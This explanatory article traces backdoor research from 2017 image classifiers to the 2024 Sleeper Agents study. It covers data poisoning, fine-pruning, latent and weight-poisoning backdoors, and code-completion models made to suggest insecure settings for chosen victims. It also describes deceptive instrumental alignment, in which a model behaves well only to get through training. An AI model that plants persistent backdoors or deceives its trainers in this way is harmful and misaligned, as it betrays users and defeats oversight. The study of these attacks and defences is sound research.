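# The Sleeper Agents result on persistent backdoors, its academic roots and its dependence on model scale

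## What is a backdoor, and why does it matter who could have found this result?

In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, and their collaborators released a paper called *Sleeper Agents*. They had trained language models to misbehave when given a hidden cue, and found that the models still did so after standard safety training. The behaviour persisted most in the largest models. The paper, by Evan Hubinger, Carson Denison, Jesse Mu and others, is named after spies who live ordinary lives until a signal activates them.

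Security researchers call a hidden behaviour of this kind a backdoor. They had studied backdoors in machine learning since 2017, at first in programs that classify images.

### A model with a secret tag

Suppose a company uses a language model to answer customers' questions about its products. Someone secretly adds a few hundred examples to the model's training data, each pairing a question that contains the meaningless tag "zq-41" with the answer "No comment." After training, the model handles ordinary questions as well as before, but it replies "No comment" whenever the tag appears. This learned response to the tag is a backdoor, the tag is its trigger, and adding the examples is data poisoning.

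Some authors use "trojan" to mean much the same thing. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) add that the trigger must be rare in normal use, or the odd behaviour will surface by accident and make users suspicious. One trigger in the 2024 study, a prompt stating that the year is 2024, meets this condition only temporarily. Few prompts would state that year during 2023, when the researchers were training their models, but many would a few months later.

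Researchers describe the amount of poisoning as the fraction of training examples an attacker alters. If the attacker alters M of N examples, the fraction is ε = M/N, so 200 poisoned examples among 10,000 give an ε of 2%. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) describes the usual case as one in which M is far smaller than N.

The main measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate:

attack success rate = (triggered inputs that produce the backdoored behaviour) ÷ (all triggered inputs tested)

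If the company's model replies "No comment" to 490 of 500 questions that contain the tag, the rate is 98%. That figure means little by itself, because a broken model that replied "No comment" to every question would score 100%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) therefore also measured clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of prompts without the trigger on which the model behaves normally. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share for prompts that contain a similar but different string, such as "zq-47". A backdoor that also responds to similar strings is easier to find, because a tester does not have to guess the exact tag.

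Now suppose the company trains the model further on several thousand good answers, none of them to a tagged question, and then repeats the test. This time 245 of the 500 tagged questions produce "No comment", a rate of 49%. Persistence is how much of the backdoor remains after such training. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) defines it as the later attack success rate divided by the initial one, which here gives 49/98, or 0.5. A weak backdoor that starts at 20% and stays at 20% has a perfect persistence of 1, so a reader needs the rates as well as the ratio.

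### How a language model is made, and where a backdoor gets in

A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to compute the probability of each possible next piece of text. Developers set those numbers in stages.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text, much of it from the public web. It adjusts the model's parameters so that the model predicts the next piece of text better. The resulting model can continue any passage, but it makes a poor assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer then trains it on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples of the kind of answer wanted. The last stage is reinforcement learning (RL). In its common form, people compare pairs of answers, a separate scoring model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model is trained further to produce answers that score well.

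Developers can use SFT and RL to produce a helpful-only model, which follows even harmful instructions. More often, they aim for a model that is helpful, honest and harmless (HHH). Safety training is SFT or RL towards that goal. It often includes adversarial training, in which testers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and then train the model to behave well on them.

A backdoor can enter at any of these stages. Pretraining is exposed because its text comes from the web, which strangers can edit. Developers often buy SFT examples from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker might infiltrate those contractors, though researchers have looked less closely at how practical that would be. The human judgements used in RL also come from many people, some of whom could be hostile. A developer who builds on someone else's model inherits any backdoor it already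 contains. This last risk is greatest with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, train further and pass on.

Safety training usually comes last, so it is the developer's final chance to remove whatever earlier stages introduced. The 2024 study followed the same order, fine-tuning backdoors into helpful-only models and then applying safety training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that backdoors planted during pretraining could also survive clean SFT and RL in fairly small models, and did so more strongly in the larger ones.

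There are plausible reasons to expect safety training to leave a backdoor in place, and plausible reasons to expect it to remove one. Training changes a model through examples, and if no example includes the trigger, training does not directly penalise the backdoored behaviour. But the effects of safety training normally extend well beyond its examples. A model that has learned to refuse one dangerous request will refuse many others that it never met in training. Hubinger, who leads the team at Anthropic that tests the company's own safety measures, recalled in AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a podcast interview, that about half the people he talked to thought safety training would obviously leave the backdoor alone, and the other half thought it would obviously remove it. By his account, safety training sometimes removed the backdoor and sometimes did not, and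 the size of the model mattered most.

### Two senses of scale

"Size" normally refers to the number of parameters. "Scale" may also refer to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Training on a piece of text takes a number of operations roughly proportional to the model's parameters, so compute grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text.

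The models that Souly and colleagues trained show how differently model size and training compute can scale. The largest had 13 billion parameters, about 22 times as many as the smallest, which had 600 million. Following a common rule of thumb, they trained each model on around twenty tokens (words or fragments of words) per parameter, so the largest was also trained on about 22 times as much text. Its training therefore used some 470 times as much compute. They also trained extra copies of the 600-million-parameter model, some on half the usual amount of text and some on double. The copies trained on double used four times as much compute as those trained on half, although all were the same size.

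The distinction between parameters and training compute matters for any claim that larger models keep backdoors better. More parameters might leave more room for an extra rule that ordinary use never disturbs. More compute makes a model more capable, which might help it separate the trigger more sharply from everything else. If a developer increases both together, comparing its small and large models does not show which one is responsible.

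A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, and the amount of computing needed to qualify keeps rising. Hubinger told AXRP that the *Sleeper Agents* team had worked from a Claude 2 model; by the time of the interview, Anthropic had already released the stronger Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Laboratories that train frontier models also train small ones for experiments and cheaper products, so their findings are not necessarily about frontier models.

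### The dangers behind the study

A language model that says "No comment" in response to a secret tag has no practical use in itself, but the 2024 study used planted backdoors as stand-ins for two more serious possibilities.

One is model poisoning, in which an attacker deliberately gives a model a backdoor. In The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, Hubinger gives the example of a model that writes exploitable code when a particular government or company uses it and sound code for everybody else. The attacker might have poisoned the pretraining data or added a round of fine-tuning that the developer never noticed, or a government might compel the developer to insert the backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues use the term only for attackers who control the model's parameters or the training process, and use "data poisoning" for attackers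 who control only the data; the study's "model poisoning" covers both. Hubinger doubts that an attack like the one in his example would threaten humanity's existence, but he considers it a real security problem.

The other possibility, which needs no attacker, is that a model might come out of training with an aim of its own, having behaved well only to get through training, and then pursue that aim. This is called deceptive alignment, or "deceptive instrumental alignment" in the study, where "instrumental" means that the good behaviour is a means to something else. Hubinger and others had described the idea years earlier in a theoretical paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization*. He compares such a model to a job applicant who wants the salary and professes a passion for the firm. On this view, safety training judges only a model's answers, so it would score a kind model the same as one that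 merely knows how a kind model would answer.

A model with a planted backdoor looks from the outside like one that has learned to deceive naturally. Both behave well on everything the trainers show them and badly on some cue that the trainers don't show them. Researchers can create a backdoor whenever they need one, unlike natural deception. Hubinger's group calls a model with a planted backdoor a "model organism", after the mice that medical researchers infect with a disease to test treatments. To make some of their models more like deceptively aligned ones, the group trained them to write out reasoning about how to get through training with a hidden goal intact.

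As the comparison with mice also shows, the study tested whether standard methods could remove such behaviour once a model had it, and did not estimate how often models would acquire it. In *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*, the blogger thezvi quotes the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who thought it very easy to argue that attackers could plant a backdoor and harder to argue that one would arise naturally. The study's researchers wrote at the time that they knew of no AI system in which anyone had found deceptive instrumental alignment. Hubinger accepts that a treatment that fails on an artificial case might work on a natural one, but he thinks the reverse could just as easily be true.

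### The historical question

Some people who work on AI safety think the field needs labs that train frontier models. *The Checklist*, an essay on Anthropic's plans written from inside the company, states that Anthropic's ability to do safety work depends in large part on access to frontier technology. This bears on why the company exists, since its founders explain in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that they started Anthropic because they expected AI to matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions and were not confident that it would go well.

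The position has a drawback that outsiders have complained about. One commenter in the forum thread *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* granted that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic face hard constraints, since the models are expensive and need funding, but feared that the two were speeding up AI progress by racing each other. Important safety findings can help justify that race if they depend on frontier models, but the race needs another justification if other people could have made them with ordinary means.

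*Sleeper Agents* is a useful test of the argument because it makes a claim about model size. Suppose safety training removes backdoors from small models but not from large ones. A university group with only small models would then have seen the training work and might have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved. Discovering that backdoors can persist would have required access to large models.

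But that sentence doesn't specify how large "large" is. The change might appear only at a size that a handful of companies could afford in 2023, or it might appear at a size that anyone could download. Researchers can also experiment on a frontier model they didn't train, if its owner grants enough access. So who could have found the result depends on what earlier researchers already knew about backdoors that survive retraining, how big the study's models were, and whether people outside frontier laboratories see the same pattern in the models they have.

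## How did backdoor research begin, and did early backdoors survive retraining?

Researchers began to backdoor image classifiers in 2017. Given a picture, these classifiers assign a probability to each label on a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". Some early backdoors survived retraining almost intact and others vanished, depending on the backdoor and on which parts of the network the new owner retrained.

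### Planting a backdoor in a classifier

The basic method comes from *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) of New York University. They considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network or downloads a trained one. The customer can check the network only by measuring its accuracy on held-out test pictures. A dishonest trainer copies some of the training pictures, adds a small pattern to each copy, changes the copies' labels, and trains the network on the originals and copies together. The researchers tested the network on ordinary pictures and then on pictures with the pattern added.

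They first tried this on handwritten digits. Their network had two convolutional layers, which pick out local shapes, followed by two fully connected layers, which combine the shapes into a label. The layer sizes in the paper imply about 280,000 parameters. In one version of the attack, adding a pattern to the bottom right corner of an image made the network read the digit as the next one up more than 99% of the time. On clean digits, the network's average error was 0.48%, against 0.50% for an honestly trained network, so the customer's test would not have revealed the backdoor.

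The second, more realistic network sorted photographs of US traffic signs into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. It had roughly 59 million parameters, again going by its layer sizes. The trigger was a yellow square or a picture of a bomb or a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. Depending on the trigger, the network classified between 90% and 94% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

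The attacker in these experiments ran the whole training process and could alter as many pictures as necessary. Chen, Liu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, assumed a much weaker attacker in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), one who knows neither the network nor its training data and can only add a few pictures. They used DeepID, a face-recognition network, and about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. Adding five slightly noisy copies of one person's photograph, labeled with another person's name, made the network misidentify that photograph in all ten repetitions of the experiment.

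Five poisoned pictures would be around 1% of the 470 or so that the average person had in the collection. Their share of all 600,000 pictures, about 0.0008%, therefore understates how much the attacker needed. For a trigger that worked on any face, Chen and colleagues needed more pictures. They added purple sunglasses to 57 and reached a success rate of about 90%, while accuracy on clean faces stayed within half a percentage point of the unpoisoned network's 97.83%. They also tried discarding the 5% of training images that differed most from the average image, but this removed none of the poisoned pictures in the two attacks they tested it on.

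### From American signs to Swedish ones

People who lacked the data or computing power to train a large classifier often used transfer learning, in which they took someone else's network and retrained its last layers for their own task. Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor would survive this. They started with a US traffic-sign network whose backdoor made it give a random wrong label to any sign carrying the trigger. Then, as an unsuspecting user would, they kept the convolutional layers unchanged and retrained all three fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs, which fall into five categories rather than the US network's three.

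| Network | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on triggered signs |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored US network, before retraining | 86.4% | 1.3% |
| Swedish network made from an honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Swedish network made from the backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| The same, with the backdoor strengthened twentyfold | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The trigger lowered the backdoored Swedish network's accuracy by 13.3 points, compared with 2.5 points for the one without a backdoor, so a small part of the backdoor had survived retraining. For attacks that aim only to cause mistakes, the same laboratory later measured success as one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered inputs to accuracy on clean inputs. On that measure, the attack's success rate was 98% before retraining and 18% afterwards, a persistence of about 0.18. The comparison is rough because the networks before and after retraining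 sorted different signs into different numbers of categories.

The fully connected layers, which the customer had replaced, held more than nine-tenths of the network's parameters. Part of the backdoor survived in the remaining layers, which were not retrained. The researchers had found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active only when the trigger was present, and the same neurons responded to it in the Swedish network. When they multiplied the weights feeding those neurons by 20 before handing the network over, the trigger reduced accuracy much more, though accuracy on clean images also fell somewhat. The 25% drop in accuracy reported in the paper's abstract comes from this strengthened version.

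### Why clean data has little effect on a backdoor

A short piece of mathematics helps to explain what might happen if the owner retrained every layer. Training adjusts a network's parameters, θ, to reduce a loss, which is a number measuring how wrong its answers are. A network trained on poisoned data has two tasks, so its loss has two parts:

L(θ) = L_clean(θ) + λ · L_trig(θ)

L_clean is the average loss on ordinary pictures with their correct labels, and L_trig is the average loss on triggered pictures with the labels the attacker wants. The weight on L_trig, λ, grows with the share of poisoned examples. Further training on clean data works to reduce only L_clean, because L_trig is no longer part of the calculation.

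L_trig can still change as a side effect. Write ∇L for the gradient of a loss, the list of how fast it changes as each parameter changes. A small training step of size η on clean data then changes the triggered loss by approximately

−η · (∇L_clean · ∇L_trig)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The step weakens the backdoor only if this expression is positive, which requires that the changes that improve the clean answers also make the attacker's answers less likely. If separate parameters handle the two tasks, few entries are large in both lists, and the total is close to zero. A good backdoored network also makes few mistakes on clean pictures to begin with, so its clean gradient is small.

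In the extreme case, a neuron outputs zero on every clean picture. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) pointed out in *Fine-Pruning* that such a neuron contributes nothing to the network's answers on clean pictures, so retraining on those pictures with gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves its weights unchanged.

### What fine-tuning achieved alone

Liu and colleagues, also at New York University, tested this reasoning. They reproduced three published backdoors: sunglasses that fooled a face-recognition network, a noise that fooled a spoken-digit recogniser, and a sticker that fooled a traffic-sign detector. The face network had three shared convolutional layers, and the speech network, a version of AlexNet, had five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. They fine-tuned each network on clean data until it stopped improving, which took a few minutes.

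| Backdoored network | Attack success before | After fine-tuning alone | After pruning and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

Persistence after fine-tuning alone was therefore 0 for faces, 0.56 for speech and 0.93 for traffic signs. Each side of the disagreement that Hubinger recalled could have cited different results from this set as support.

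Inactive neurons explain the traffic-sign result well, but not the face result. Liu and colleagues also found neurons in the face network that were inactive on clean pictures and active on triggered ones, yet fine-tuning removed that backdoor completely. Perhaps the triggered response also relied on other weights, which clean training did change.

In fine-pruning, the defender runs clean inputs through the network, records how active each neuron in the last convolutional layer is, and removes the least active ones until accuracy on clean inputs starts to fall. Fine-tuning then restores the lost accuracy. Pruning alone cut the backdoors' success rates to 0% for face recognition, 13% for speech recognition and 35% for traffic signs.

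The researchers then designed an attack against their own defence. An attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into the same neurons that handle clean inputs and leave quiet neurons as decoys. By the argument above, this should expose the backdoor to fine-tuning. It did for traffic signs, where fine-tuning alone now reduced the success rate from 89.9% to 41.9%. It did not make the speech backdoor easier to remove, and fine-tuning left a success rate of 52%, down from 78%. Pruning and fine-tuning together worked better overall, although they still left 36.6% for traffic signs. Liu and colleagues accepted that a cleverer attacker might find parameters that let the backdoor survive clean training, and they had tested only convolutional networks.

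### Backdoors made to be inherited

In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) at the University of Chicago designed a backdoor to survive transfer learning intact. An ordinary backdoor connects the trigger to a label in the network's final layer, which transfer learning discards. The researchers connected the trigger to an earlier layer instead and called the result a latent backdoor.

Suppose the target is a person whom the original network, the "teacher", does not recognise. The attacker finds the typical pattern of activity, φ, that the target's photographs produce at some internal layer K, and then trains the teacher to reduce

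ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ · D(F_K(x̃), φ)

The first term is the usual loss on a clean picture x with label y. In the second, x̃ is the picture with the trigger added, F_K(x̃) is the activity it produces at layer K, and D measures how far that activity is from φ. The objective has the same two parts as before, but the triggered part now applies to an internal layer instead of the final answer. The attacker then restores the teacher's original final layer, so the target's name appears nowhere in the network. A customer who later adds the target to the list of labels trains a new final layer to connect φ with the name, which completes the backdoor.

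After the customer's retraining, the attack succeeded 96.6% of the time in a four-layer digit network. It succeeded every time in an eight-layer traffic-sign network and in the face and iris networks adapted from the 16-layer VGG-Face, which has well over 100 million parameters. The attacker never needed more than 50 pictures of the target. In the face experiment, clean accuracy was 91.8%, compared with 97.4% for a network made from a clean teacher.

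These results depended on the customer not retraining the backdoored layers. In the face network the backdoor was at layer 14 of 16, and when Yao and colleagues let retraining alter any earlier layer, the success rate fell to 0%. But customers usually had too few pictures to retrain a whole network without losing accuracy, and tutorials from Google and Facebook suggested retraining only the last layer. The latent backdoor therefore survived retraining as people commonly practised it.

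The same paper contains an early claim about network size. When the attacker had only one picture of the target, the average success rate was 46.6% in the four-layer network, 70.1% in the eight-layer one, and, in the 16-layer one, 92.4% for faces and 78.6% for irises. Yao and colleagues thought larger networks had more freedom to adjust their internal features to fit the trigger. But the task changed along with the network, and changing only the task moved the 16-layer result by nearly 14 points. The figures also measure how well an attacker could plant a backdoor from very little data, not how much of an established backdoor survives further training.

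### Reconstructing the trigger

*Neural Cleanse*, a 2019 paper by Wang, Yao and colleagues, proposed a way for defenders to work out a backdoor's trigger and add it to the clean training data. The researchers were at the University of California, Santa Barbara, the University of Chicago and Virginia Tech.

Their method takes each label in turn and searches for the smallest change that would make the network give that label to every picture. For a normal label the change has to be large, since it must make the network label cats, trucks and frogs all as ships, for example. For a backdoored label a small patch is enough, because the trigger already provides a shortcut. The method then gives each label an anomaly index based on how far the size of its change is from the median. An index above 2 marks the label as suspicious, and *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (2024)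 gives a 95% chance that such a label is a real outlier.

The defender can then remove the backdoor by stamping the reconstructed trigger on clean pictures, keeping their correct labels, and training the model on them, as *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) summarises. The training objective again includes triggered pictures, but now with their correct labels instead of the attacker's label, so training acts directly against the backdoor.

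The search finds only the kind of trigger it is designed to look for. Wang, Mei and colleagues observed in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that such methods rely on the trigger being a fixed pattern of pixels and miss others, such as a change in a picture's overall style. In *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), two versions of an attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, produced maximum indices of 1.65 and 0.81, so Neural Cleanse rated both networks clean. When Yao and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on a network that had inherited a latent backdoor, it reconstructed a trigger quite unlike the real one. They could not run it on the teacher because the target's label was missing. The method also needs a list of labels, which a language model that writes free text does not have.

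### An earlier "Sleeper Agent"

The 2024 paper's name is nearly the same as that of *Sleeper Agent* (2021), in which Souri, Fowl and colleagues described an unrelated attack on image classifiers. They worked at Johns Hopkins University, the University of Maryland and New York University, and presented the attack at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2022.

They wanted to hide the poisoning from anyone who inspected the training data. A stop sign with a yellow square and the wrong label is easy to notice. Their poisoned pictures have correct labels and no trigger, only faint alterations of at most 16 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. The attacker chooses these alterations so that the pictures' training gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the triggered loss. Training on them therefore makes the network better at the attacker's task, even though the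 trigger never appears in training.

Souri and colleagues tested the attack on ResNet-18, an 18-layer network with around 11 million parameters, which they trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. When the attacker altered 500 pictures, 1% of the training set, the network misclassified 85% of triggered pictures from the chosen class as the attacker wanted, compared with 25% when the attacker altered 50. Two other network designs misclassified 73% and 75% of the triggered pictures at the same 1%.

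These figures come from freshly trained networks, so they do not measure persistence. They do qualify the argument about clean data, because they show that examples without the trigger can greatly change triggered behaviour if the two gradients align. The attackers arranged this alignment deliberately, whereas a defender who does not know the trigger could only hope for a similar one in the opposite direction.

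### Public contests

By the early 2020s, governments and competition organisers were also working on the problem. The US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, ran a programme called TrojAI with the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, by Majurski, Juba and colleagues, reports that the partners built reference datasets and set a challenge to detect trojans in them. Its example of a trojan is a stop sign with a yellow square, as in *BadNets*. IARPA published the results of each round on a leaderboard and analysed the conditions in which the detectors worked.

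A separate competition, the *Trojan Detection Challenge*, ran from July to November 2022 and advertised a $50,000 reward. In one track, participants had to predict which networks in a set contained trojans. In another, they built trojaned networks, and the organisers ran several detectors on the entries to find the ones that were hardest to catch. Neither track required participants to show whether a trojan would survive further training.

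## What was known about backdoors in language models by the end of 2023?

By the end of 2023, university researchers had planted backdoors in language models and shown that some of them survived further training on ordinary tasks. They had also made code-completion models recommend insecure settings, and had begun to attack the data used to train language models as assistants. *Sleeper Agents* cites six of these studies as earlier work on robust backdoors. Two, both first released in 2020, come closest to its experiments. One tested whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning, and the other made models suggest insecure code.

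### Downloaded models

By 2020, people who wanted a spam filter or a sentiment classifier usually downloaded a pretrained language model and fine-tuned it on their own examples. They commonly retrained every layer. The latent backdoors that Yao and colleagues had built for image networks survived only if the user left the early layers unchanged, so an attacker targeting text models needed a backdoor that could withstand changes anywhere in the network.

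Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) at Carnegie Mellon University described a backdoor they had built in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*. They worked mainly with the base version of BERT, a Google language model with about 110 million parameters, often used to classify text. In their scenario, an attacker alters BERT's parameters and publishes the result as a useful starting point. A victim downloads it and fine-tunes all its parameters on clean data for their own task. The triggers were five rare strings, including "cf" and "bb". When a trigger was present, the finished classifier was supposed to label a negative film review positive, a toxic post harmless, or a spam email legitimate. The researchers inserted one trigger into each film review, which averaged 11 words, and 30 into each email, which averaged 328 words.

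Rare triggers prevented accidental activation and also helped the backdoor survive fine-tuning. If the trigger were a common word, it would appear in the victim's data, and fine-tuning would teach the model its normal meaning again.

The simplest attack trains BERT on poisoned examples and then hands it over. Kurita and colleagues pointed out that this solves the wrong problem, since the attacker cares about how the model behaves after the victim has changed it. With L_trig again standing for the loss on triggered inputs, and FT(θ) for the parameters that result when the victim fine-tunes θ, the attacker wants

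θ_P = arg min L_trig(FT(θ))

Solving this exactly would mean working out the result of a whole fine-tuning run for every candidate θ. The researchers used an approximation instead, and trained the model to reduce

L_trig(θ) + λ · max(0, −∇L_trig(θ) · ∇L_clean(θ))

where L_clean is the loss on the victim's task and λ sets the strength of the second term. The dot product is the same one that decides whether a step of clean training weakens a backdoor in an image classifier. The second term is above zero only when fine-tuning would wear the backdoor away, and it pushes the parameters towards a region where that happens less. An attacker who does not have the victim's data can estimate L_clean from a public dataset for a similar task.

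Kurita and colleagues also changed the triggers' embeddings before poisoning the model. An embedding is the list of numbers a language model stores for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Fine-tuning hardly changes the embedding of a word that never appears in the training data. The researchers therefore gave the triggers the average embedding of ten words that already suggested the target label, such as "great" and "excellent" for film reviews. A rare word's embedding is useful here for much the same reason as the inactive neurons in image networks, because clean data barely affects either.

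The table gives the attack success rates after fine-tuning when the attacker has the victim's dataset. "Harsher" fine-tuning used steps two and a half times as large, each computed from a quarter as many examples.

| Task | Fine-tuning | Simple poisoning | With both techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Standard | 100% | 100% |
| Film reviews | Harsher | 39.5% | 63.1% |
| Toxic posts | Standard | 99.2% | 100% |
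| Toxic posts | Harsher | 56.7% | 100% |
| Spam | Standard | 97.1% | 57.8% |

The 97.1% for spam is misleading because simple poisoning had damaged the classifier so badly that no user would have kept it. Its macro F1 on clean email, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, was 41, compared with 99 for an unpoisoned model. With both techniques, the score was 98.8. The researchers suspected that spam was the hardest case because the emails contained so many obvious signs of spam.

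The simple attack became unreliable when the attacker had to guess at the victim's data. When BERT was poisoned with long film reviews from IMDb and the victim then fine-tuned it on short film reviews, the attack succeeded only 14.5% of the time, although poisoning with Yelp or Amazon reviews gave a 100% success rate. The two techniques together gave 100% in all three cases.

Kurita and colleagues did not report success rates before fine-tuning, so persistence, the success rate after fine-tuning divided by the rate before it, cannot be calculated exactly. But the initial rate cannot have been above 100%, so persistence cannot be lower than the later rate. It was therefore at least 0.58 for spam and at least 0.63 for film reviews after the harsher fine-tuning.

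The victim's choice of fine-tuning settings mattered a great deal, even when the victim knew nothing of the attack. The harsher fine-tuning also lowered an unpoisoned model's accuracy on film reviews from 92.9% to 90.9%. It had a larger effect on XLNet, another pretrained model, where the success rate with both techniques fell from 100% to 40.2% and an unpoisoned model's accuracy fell from 93.9% to 85.4%. Kurita and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning with steps almost large enough to make training break down could be an effective countermeasure.

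They also proposed that defenders look for triggers by inserting each word in the vocabulary separately into some sample texts and recording how often it changes the label. In the film-review and toxicity models, the triggers stood out as rare words with an unusually strong effect. They were harder to pick out in the spam model, where the backdoor was weaker. The researchers expected multi-word triggers to require a better method. An attacker can also choose triggers that would not look odd to a defender. When the triggers were the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia, the success rate on film reviews was again 100%.

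Almost four years before *Sleeper Agents*, this was clear evidence that a backdoor in a language model could survive fine-tuning of all the model's parameters. But the model could only assign labels, and the fine-tuning was meant just to teach it to sort reviews, posts or emails.

### Insecure code

In *You Autocomplete Me* (2020), Schuster, Song and colleagues at Tel Aviv University, Cornell and Columbia attacked two code-completion models, which suggest code as a programmer types. One was a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's text generator, with more than 100 million parameters. The other followed the design of Pythia, which Microsoft had used in its Visual Studio editor, and had roughly 24 million parameters, judging by the size of its vocabulary and embeddings. The researchers trained both on 2,800 popular collections of Python code from GitHub. Training took 12 hours for GPT-2 and 15 for Pythia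 on a single gaming graphics card.

They chose three insecure suggestions. The first was ECB, an encryption mode that encrypts each block of a message separately, so identical blocks still match after encryption. The second was SSLv3, an obsolete protocol for secure connections. The third was using too few iterations to turn a password into an encryption key, which makes the password easier to guess.

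Victims in this study write their own code, so the attacker cannot insert a strange word as the trigger. The trigger had to be something programmers would write anyway, namely the point in a program where they choose an encryption mode, a protocol or a number of iterations. A second form of the attack targeted a particular developer or organisation. The attacker looked for features that appear throughout that victim's files and rarely elsewhere, such as a copyright line or the name of an internal module. The poisoned examples showed the insecure choice when those features were present, and a secure choice in the same coding situation when they were absent. The result is a small working version of Hubinger's later example, a model that writes exploitable code only for a chosen victim.

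Schuster and colleagues planted the backdoors either by fine-tuning a finished model or by adding files to a model's training data. The table covers the first method and shows the share of test files in which the insecure option was the model's top suggestion. The last column shows the results after fine-pruning, a defence that Liu and colleagues had developed for image networks.

| Model | Insecure suggestion | Victim | Before the attack | After the attack | After fine-pruning |
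|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ECB | Everyone | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-2 | SSLv3 | Everyone | 2.2% | 93.0% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 | ECB | One project | 0% | 73.6% | 0% |
| GPT-2 | SSLv3 | One project | 3.4% | 69.6% | 3.3% |
| Pythia | SSLv3 | Everyone | 0% | 92.7% | 37.7% |
| Pythia | SSLv3 | One project | 0% | 58.2% | 33.7% |

The figures for one project are averages over separate attacks on ten projects. When the attack was meant to make GPT-2 suggest ECB in a single project, the model made ECB its top suggestion in only 0.3% of other people's files. Attackers who could only add training files had less control. Their version of the attack succeeded in 49.5% of the targeted files but also affected 22% of the others. Ordinary use would have revealed little in either case, because GPT-2's five suggestions included the right answer 92.7% of the time before the attacks and still about 92% of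 the time after most of them.

The researchers tried to remove the backdoor by fine-pruning, which meant removing the least active 80% of units in the model's last layer and then fine-tuning the model on clean code. This eliminated the backdoor in GPT-2 but not in Pythia, where SSLv3 remained the top suggestion often enough to give a persistence of 0.41 for the attack on everyone and 0.58 for the attack on one project. These figures understate what was left, because programmers using these tools usually see all five suggestions, and SSLv3 was still among Pythia's five in 99.5% of the test files after fine-pruning, compared with 4.2% in an unattacked model.

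Because the researchers combined pruning with fine-tuning, their results do not show what fine-tuning alone would have done. The larger model lost its backdoor and the smaller one kept part of it, but this is not evidence about the effect of size, because the two models also had different architectures and read code in different forms.

Schuster and colleagues nevertheless concluded that existing defences were largely ineffective. They objected to fine-pruning because it reduced accuracy by as much as 2.3 percentage points for GPT-2 and 6.9 for Pythia. They also tested two methods for finding poisoned files in the training data, supplying both with some of the attacker's files as a guide. For the ECB attack on all users of GPT-2, the methods caught 86% and 80% of the poisoned files, but they also flagged 81% and 83% of the clean ones.

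The study is thus a closer precedent for the insecure code in *Sleeper Agents* than for its persistence. The planted behaviour was also much simpler than in *Sleeper Agents*. Each backdoor changed a single setting at a predictable point in a program, whereas a model that writes passages of vulnerable code has to find a place where a flaw would fit.

### Instructions as triggers

Over the next few years, developers increasingly trained language models to follow written instructions. In instruction tuning, a form of SFT, the training examples cover many tasks, and each includes a description of what to do. Developers often collected these descriptions from large groups of volunteers or paid workers, which gave attackers another way to plant a backdoor.

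Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), at Harvard, three campuses in California and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, examined this route in *Instructions as Backdoors*. They used FLAN-T5-large, a Google model with 770 million parameters. The attacker changes only the instruction attached to some training examples, leaving the texts and their correct labels unchanged. All the altered examples carry the same label, so the model learns to give that label whenever the altered instruction appears. The attack could work with as little as 1% of the training examples poisoned. In the most successful version, ChatGPT wrote the instruction. A person checking the data would see sensible texts, accurate labels and a plausible instruction.

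Xu and colleagues tried this on film reviews, hate speech, the emotions in tweets, and types of question, with an average attack success rate of 95.4%. Inserting rare words into the texts themselves, which had worked well for Kurita and colleagues, averaged only 17.1%. The two results do not conflict, because Kurita's attacker could also attach false labels to the poisoned examples, put the trigger in half of all the examples used in poisoning, and adjust the parameters directly. Xu and colleagues thought their attack did better because models trained on instructions give more weight to the instruction than to the text that follows.

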